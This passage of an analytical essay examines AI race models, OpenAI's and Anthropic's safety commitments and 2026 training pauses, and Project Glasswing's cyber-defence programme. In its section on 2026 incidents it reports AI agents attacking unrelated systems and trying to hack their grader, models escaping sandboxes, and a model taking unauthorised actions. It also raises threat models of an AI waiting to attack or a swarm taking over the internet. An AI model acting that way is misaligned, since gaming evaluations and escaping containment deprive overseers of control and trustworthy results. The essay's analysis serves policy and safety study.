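If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win. Mutual pause is stable only if 0.5 is more than 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so *C* must exceed 2.33. The builders are in a prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below that value and a trust dilemma if it is above.

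But pausing alone is never best, however large *C* is. If B races, the risk of disaster is 15% whatever A does, so the cost of disaster cancels out of A's decision, and A might as well race and get an even chance of winning. For the same reason, Tan finds that catastrophe doesn't deter builders. He assumes that if one holds back, the other will go ahead.

When A is unsure what B will do, the size of the catastrophe matters again. At *C* = 3, A should pause only if it is more than 81% confident that B will pause, but at *C* = 10 that threshold falls to 27%.

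With *W* = 1, defeat is worth 0, so *C* measures how much worse a disaster would be than defeat, relative to how much better victory would be. A government that thinks foreign domination is as bad as extinction has *C* = 0 and will race. One that cares most about keeping its people alive could have a *C* far above 2.33. Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of *C* are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. The evidence is fairly weak, because a leader can worry more about AI and still fear defeat just as much.

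Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause much easier. If *W* = 0.5, a mutual pause is worth 0.75 to each builder and is stable once *C* exceeds 0.67. If *W* is below 0.3, a builder is no better off racing alone than pausing, even when *C* is zero. Tan therefore proposes sharing the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a promise companies make in advance to share very large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea using Armstrong and colleagues' model.

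*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches much the same result with a simpler model. Let *v* be the advantage of finishing first, *x* the chance that a country finishes first if only its rival races, and *c* the cost to both countries of racing. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)*v* is greater than *c*. If it is less than *c*, mutual restraint is stable too.

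In their second model, the countries also earn returns from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Suppose a country would gain 0.3, after allowing for the risk, by racing in the year AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving each year, restraint is stable if holding back earns the country at least 0.033 more than racing in years when AGI does not arrive. With a 50% chance, holding back must earn at least 0.3 more. An agreement that works while AGI is distant may therefore fail as AGI gets close, unless the countries increase the rewards for keeping the agreement.

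### A cautious leader and a laggard that races

Roussel and colleagues' full model adds a capability gap, Δ, and uncertainty, σ, about what it takes to build a superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against one that pauses gains 0.15 in capability. There are four possible outcomes:

- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.
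- In *Trust*, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- In *Preemption*, both race.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion happens when the leader is far enough ahead to have a good chance of winning even if it pauses. The leader pauses because it prefers a somewhat lower chance of winning to a 15% risk of disaster. The laggard keeps going because it would probably lose if it paused too, and the leader's pause gives it a chance to win.

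The table below applies their formulas with *C* = 2, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | What the builders do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 2.7% |

With these numbers, a small lead is worse than none. Once the gap exceeds about 0.03, the laggard will race even if the leader pauses. The leader will not pause against a racing laggard until the gap reaches about 0.17, so between those two values both race. A builder that pulls slightly ahead of an equal rival could therefore end a pause that both would otherwise have kept.

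This problem disappears if *C* is above about 4.2, because the laggard then also prefers to pause when the leader does, whatever the gap.

Greater uncertainty also makes pausing alone more attractive, because a builder that does so still has some chance of winning. For equal builders, pausing alone is best if *C* is above 8.9 when σ = 0.1, or above 2.2 when σ = 0.2. In the simplified illustration, pausing alone was never best, but only because a lone racer was certain to win.

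### A builder that believes it is the safe one

In all of these models, a long lead helps a careful builder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when abilities are public, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, up to complete safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead can pause and still expect to win.

A careful builder with a short lead may do more harm by fighting to keep it than by letting a rival win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *e* = 1 means that a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams and a lead of 0.3, the leader then cuts its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it had instead committed to complete safety and let its rival know, the rival could have won with a safety level just below 0.7 and would have had no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster would then have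 been about 30%, less than half as high.

This works less well with several rivals, because they still have to race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies that each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. Gan assumes that this race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rule that made all three slow down would cut that chance to 6%. If only one company slowed to the same pace, the other two would cut the share of computing power they put into capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%. One company's restraint therefore reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as the common rule would.

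Extra safety work also reduces risk less than it seems to. If every company in Gan's model raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, each would feel safe enough to race harder, and the share spent on research would rise from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if the companies also followed a common rule on speed.

A careful group that enters the race also adds a competitor. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The companies in the model are all equally careful, so a newcomer much safer than the others might still do more good than harm.

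Whether trying to be first makes the world safer depends partly on what rivals would have done otherwise. Suppose developers A and B are equally likely to win a race, but A's AI has a 5% risk of disaster and B's has 25%. If B would race anyway, A lowers the overall risk from 25% to 15% by joining. If B would have paused, A provokes it to race and raises the risk from zero to 15%. A's effort therefore lowers the expected risk only if there was more than a 60% chance that B would have raced anyway.

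Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. It reports that players were more likely to develop AI unsafely after a rival had done so, and that being ahead or behind also affected their choices. Once the analysis accounted for these factors, players' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their later choices. The result comes from exploratory analysis of a simple game, so it is at most suggestive about companies or governments.

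### When every builder believes this

Tan calls the belief that one must win because one is safer the "Saviour's Trap". Let *D* be the cost of a catastrophe, and let π be the probability that a builder's AI is safe. A builder that compares itself with a less careful rival sees an additional benefit in finishing first, equal to

D(π_self − π_rival).

If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good, and a builder thinks its AI is 95% likely to be safe and its rival's 75%, the reduced risk of catastrophe from winning is worth twice as much to the builder as the prize. The more it fears catastrophe, the more it wants to win, so it hurries. If it thought both AIs were equally safe, fear of a shared catastrophe would give it no reason to hurry.

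Two builders can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. In the simplified illustration, suppose each builder's true risk is 15%, but each thinks its own is 5% and its rival's is 25%. Racing alone then seems worth 0.95 − 0.05*C*, so a mutual pause is stable only if *C* is above 9, rather than 2.33, the threshold under the true risks. At *C* = 5, both race, although they could have kept a pause if they had known those risks. Neither makes the world safer by racing, because the chance of disaster is 15% whoever wins.

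Even when a pause would be stable, their beliefs mean each builder needs more confidence that the other will pause. At *C* = 10, it needs to be 97% confident, compared with 27% if its beliefs were accurate. However bad the disaster, the confidence it needs never falls below 67%, because pausing would risk leaving the world to a rival it considers five times as dangerous.

Builders also make honest mistakes about when an AI is safe enough to launch. Tan connects this to the *unilateralist's curse*, a problem that Bostrom and others described. If several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who most underestimates its dangers is likely to take it. If five builders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging their AI safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one makes this mistake.

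An outside evaluator could help by estimating every builder's risk the same way. If A and B in the illustration both accepted an estimate of 15%, the threshold would return to 2.33. But each would have to trust the evaluator more than its own staff. That might be difficult for a builder whose founders started it because they distrusted everyone else.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume a builder can keep its lead, but rivals can copy its methods, hire its staff or steal its AI. In the table for a cautious leader, a leak that cut the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 5.7% to 15%, because the gap would then be too small for the leader to pause.

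Complete openness might discourage racing. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by racing and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan accepts that companies publish more slowly and less completely in practice, and that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

The models also usually end when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If three more builders followed a safe winner and each had a 15% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 39%. If the first AI had won only a partial victory, it might be unable to stop the others or defend against them. Abraham and colleagues add that the country in second place may benefit from the first one's work, which would weaken the reason to race.

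The AI makes no choices in any of the models. Disaster is a chance event whose probability depends on how careful the builders were. A win that counts as safe in the models could therefore produce an AI like Saklakov's that is waiting for a good moment to attack. The attack's chance of success might also depend on the race, since builders in a hurry are likely to give the AI more access and watch it less closely.

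The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues also leave out inspection, though Abraham and colleagues think that agreements to hold back will depend on it. In the simplified illustration with *C* = 3, suppose A is only 50% confident that B is pausing and needs to be 81% confident to pause too. If B passed an inspection that catches 80% of cheating and never accuses an honest builder, A's confidence would rise to 83%, which is enough. At *C* = 10, A would pause without any inspection if it had accurate beliefs about the risks. But if A thought its own AI was five times as safe as B's, the inspection would have to catch about 97% of cheating for A to pause.

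## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies founded to build safe AI at the frontier

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic distrusted whoever was ahead in AI at the time and started companies they expected to be more careful. Those companies now build some of the strongest models in the world. Their history is the closest thing to a test of the build-first strategy, though neither company has announced a plan to shut down everyone else's AI if it succeeds.

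### Why OpenAI started, and its promise to step aside

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is a short version of the build-first argument. In OpenAI's gentler public announcement that December, its founders wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

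In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Until then, OpenAI would in practice have to compete, because it insisted on being at the cutting edge. It believed that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

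A believable promise of this kind could make a race safer. In the race models, builders cut safety because a rival may overtake them, and a leader would not have to fear a rival that had promised to help. But OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were safety-conscious. If two companies made the same promise and each thought the other was careless, both could race to the end without breaking it.

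OpenAI has since moved away from the promise. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns. The cap was meant to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit, but OpenAI dropped it when it restructured in 2025. Desmarais reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) that the company's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could be more useful than the old promise because it involves governments, but it is so vague that OpenAI could hardly break it.

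### Anthropic's Race to the Top

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei explains why in the second of his essays on pacing AI. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, and so isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. He thought a company that did this well could reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own.

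Amodei calls this the Race to the Top. Anthropic would publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and its good practices would attract talented people, so rivals would have to match those practices. He says the idea is not to hurry to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. On this account, Anthropic is not following the build-first strategy, which needs a careful builder to win. The Race to the Top only needs a careful builder to be successful enough that others imitate it.

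The difference is smaller in practice. Amodei admits that the approach works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he accepts something like a race between countries even though he rejects one between companies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate, so getting everyone to adopt them would not be worth a faster race. Amodei says the approach still works, though somewhat less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. If that is right, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep most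 of its influence.

The two companies also differ over what a safe superintelligence would be. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want people to stay in control, which is the aim of a controllable AI. Some Anthropic employees have come to think that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, according to reporting that Lotz summarises. That would require a friendly AI, since nobody could correct it afterwards. Amodei disputes the reporting and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

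### What rivals copied, and what they hurried

Amodei's best evidence for the Race to the Top comes from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But he doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz likes the method but points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

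The clearest public example is the scaling policy, a document in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so rivals might have written similar policies without Anthropic's example.

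One company's progress also appears to make others hurry. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google announced a competitor, Bard, within ten weeks. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Its decision to hold Claude back may have delayed the commercial race, but by several months at most. The race later seems to have reduced the time for testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess its newest models, down from months.

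A dispute in early 2026 shows that competition can both punish and reward a company for limiting how its AI is used. According to Desmarais, Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agents to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Anthropic therefore lost a customer, and the military still had access to AI. But some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest, which is the kind of reward that the Race to the Top relies on.

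### Promises that depend on who is ahead

Anthropic has also weakened a promise. Its 2023 scaling policy committed it to pause training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the 2026 revision, it would delay development to contain a catastrophic risk only while it believed it had a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

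The new condition matches the race models' predictions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader pauses against a racing rival only if it is far enough ahead to have a good chance of winning anyway. Under the 2026 policy, the safeguards are weakest when the companies are closest together, which is also when each has the strongest reason to hurry. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic counted only a six-month lead as significant, the commitment would hardly ever apply.

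If Anthropic had kept its old promise while a less careful company carried on, the next dangerous model would have come from that company. A commitment that Anthropic would abandon under pressure is also worth little, and it might mislead governments into thinking they need not act. But changing the promise when it became inconvenient makes Anthropic's next promise harder to believe.

OpenAI's old Charter and Anthropic's new policy would work well together. Under the Charter, a company that was behind would stop competing, which would lengthen the leader's lead, and the policy would then require the leader to use that lead for safety. But the two commitments belong to different companies, and OpenAI's current principles leave its commitment out.

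### Incidents and pauses in 2026

During 2026 both companies began saying publicly that the race was too fast. One reason was what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

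These agents were misaligned and, in a small way, hostile. Amodei worries that equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so a careful builder can't treat this as one rival's mistake.

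In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief describes it as a request for the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately.

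The companies also paused some of their own work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

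That month Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
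3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Rivals can ignore those recommendations, though, and he had wanted governments to require the steps.

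Altman was also looking for a joint arrangement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, though agreement might be difficult. Yet the first goal OpenAI listed in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* in September was to build an automated AI researcher. OpenAI wants to use it to work on alignment, among other things, but it could also speed up the race that Altman wanted to slow.

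On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Incidents had prompted the earlier pauses, but Amodei said none had prompted this one. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

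Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to impose a longer wait on every company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The waits are meant to prevent a chain of AIs from each building the next without human involvement.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who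 would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Amodei's evaluators could do some of that checking, so the two proposals would work better together than alone. OpenAI's limits also address a problem that one careful builder cannot solve, because they would apply to every later model from every company that agreed to them. But they would not restrict companies that refused.

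### What a six-week delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's modelling gave a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a simulation in which AI helps researchers build better AI. Anthropic's staff can continue this research while one pretraining run is delayed. They can test ideas and improve methods with the models they already have, and in January they can use what they have learned. They mainly lose whatever extra help the new model would have given.

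By a rough calculation, going without the new model for 42 days loses about two and a half days of progress if the model would have made research 6% faster, and three weeks if it would have made research 50% faster. This calculation is much simpler than the Project's simulation, but it shows why a delay matters more if new models greatly speed up research.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence (ASI). The table combines their results with Lifland's.

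| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
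| 60–90-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain and assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Research also continues during each wait, using a model that is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström therefore calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

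Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two, if developers used it to improve alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day rule would add only about four months. The six-week delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer or harder to steal, since those benefits don't depend on postponing dangerous AI elsewhere.

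### Whether one company should pause alone

Even by halting completely, a leading company acting alone cannot delay dangerous AI by more than its lead unless its example slows others down. If it is three months ahead and stops for a year while its closest rival continues at the same speed, the rival builds dangerous AI three months later than the leader would have.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, which helps explain how it can set Anthropic back in the race while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

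A reader of that post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop completely. In the reader's example, Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does instead. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. This is the reasoning behind Tan's Saviour's Trap, and OpenAI's staff could make the same calculation with the companies reversed.

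The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks critics of a pause by a single company usually attack a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its capabilities work, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which would be much easier than first negotiating a definition with everyone else.

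A pause is worth trying at a much lower chance of persuading the other companies if Anthropic can resume afterward. Suppose that, in the reader's example, there is a 95% chance that things go well if every company slows down. A permanent stop then beats racing only if it has more than a 57% chance of persuading the others. But if Anthropic can resume after a short pause, and the lost time lowers its chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 78% when the others don't follow, it should try the pause if there is more than a 12% chance that they will.

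Irving admits that it is not always easier to persuade a company to accept a conditional pause. Its executives must decide whether rivals have really followed, often from ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely act on. Outside evaluators at each company could help. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the company in the lead can likewise risk waiting for its rival only if each can see what the other is doing.

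Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. Amodei, who opposes a complete halt, thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is. Limits within democratic countries might provide enough time if alignment takes one extra year of work, but not if it takes ten.

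### Charges of self-interest

Critics of the July statement accused its signatories of virtue signalling and of regulatory capture, or using regulation to protect established companies from competition. The AI Daily Brief also reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that Anthropic's call in June wasn't genuine and that Amodei wants to keep going at full speed.

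A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models when it paused, and was about to work on a later stage of training anyway. OpenAI had a commercial reason to save computing power in September. Siddiqui reports that demand for its new model was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a pause in training could free up chips for paying customers. Neither point shows that a pause was fake, but both make it hard for outsiders to judge how much the companies gave up by pausing.

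The companies reply that restraint has cost them money. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules are necessary because careful companies will otherwise fall behind. This answers the complaint that they could simply stop by themselves. But if restraint is as costly as they say, each has a strong reason to abandon it when the other does not follow, which makes their voluntary promises weak.

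Amodei can cite his own proposals against the charge of regulatory capture. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect its own position would probably ask for the opposite. But expensive testing rules could be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a small competitor, so his proposals could serve the company's interests even if they are sincere.

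Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes does not, and in other cases has little choice. That seems fairer than either full trust or Giansiracusa's dismissal. Motives matter less if somebody can check the behaviour. An evaluator who could see how Anthropic used its computers could tell whether a delay was real, whatever Amodei's reasons for announcing it.

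### The missing comparison

Amodei's main claim is that AI can be less risky overall with Anthropic than without it. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed since 2021 without Anthropic, or since 2015 without OpenAI. If Anthropic had not been founded, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or helped it move faster, or they might have left AI altogether.

Gan's race model gives a rough idea of how much a new company must reduce risk to offset the competition it adds. A third company no more careful than the first two would have to spread practices that cut the risk by about 29% to bring it back to its previous level. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals, but getting them to copy a few of its policies would not necessarily be enough.

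Rivals' internal records might show whether they adopted scaling policies because of Anthropic, the British government or their own worries. They might also show whether managers shortened safety tests because they feared a competitor's release. But even complete records could not establish how soon another company would have built the same models, and the case for or against founding Anthropic depends heavily on that date.

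## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the strongest model first

Outsiders have measured how long Anthropic kept one particular lead, though they can't measure the company's overall effect on AI. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was better than any other at attacking simulated computer networks and very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything as good. This programme, Project Glasswing, is a small test of whether an AI builder can use a lead to protect people. It is much milder than a pivotal act, because it doesn't stop anyone from building AI.

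### The programme and its forecast

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with eleven partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and many commercial products depend on it.

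Project Glasswing's stated aim was to give defenders a lasting advantage. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic thought other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful with them.

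Google joined Glasswing even though it competes with Anthropic in AI. Repairs to Google's software help Google no matter who builds the best model, so the project gave a rival a reason to cooperate. Critch expects a planned pivotal act to discourage rivals from cooperating.

At the launch, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, some in power, water and healthcare, and predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

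### How long the lead lasted

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one of these tests, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The table gives the Institute's results for 2026, including those from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December.

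| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | none |
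| December | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

By this measure, OpenAI caught up within 23 days, about an eighth of the shortest period Anthropic had forecast. Three successes in ten runs are hardly better than two, and GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks. But the newer version of Mythos Preview pulled ahead again in May, so Anthropic may have kept a narrower lead for longer.

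Attackers were further behind than OpenAI was. In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. But as Axios had reported, the public version had strict safeguards, and OpenAI offered versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders. A criminal who wanted to use GPT-5.5 would have had to get around the public version's safeguards.

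Safeguards do much less on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and remove them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two security companies had found one such model, GLM-5.2, on a par with leading American models in their tests. But in July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed only about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

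In September OpenAI began a general release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview had been the strongest model on that test in May. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival therefore lasted about three weeks, and defenders' lead over most attackers probably lasted closer to five months. Both are shorter than Anthropic's minimum of six months.

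A given lead in ability also lasts for less time than it used to. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A developer whose model could handle tasks twice as long as its rival's would have been eight months ahead at the first rate, but less than five months ahead at the second.

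*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives several caveats to the December results: the Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

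### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic published the project's first results on 22 May in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

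Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without telling anyone which flaws Mythos Preview found. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme. Anthropic publishes running totals for that part. The May figures for reports and patches below are from a copy posted by Openwall (2026), a security project, and the November ones are from Anthropic (2026).

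| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number still waiting for a patch tripled.

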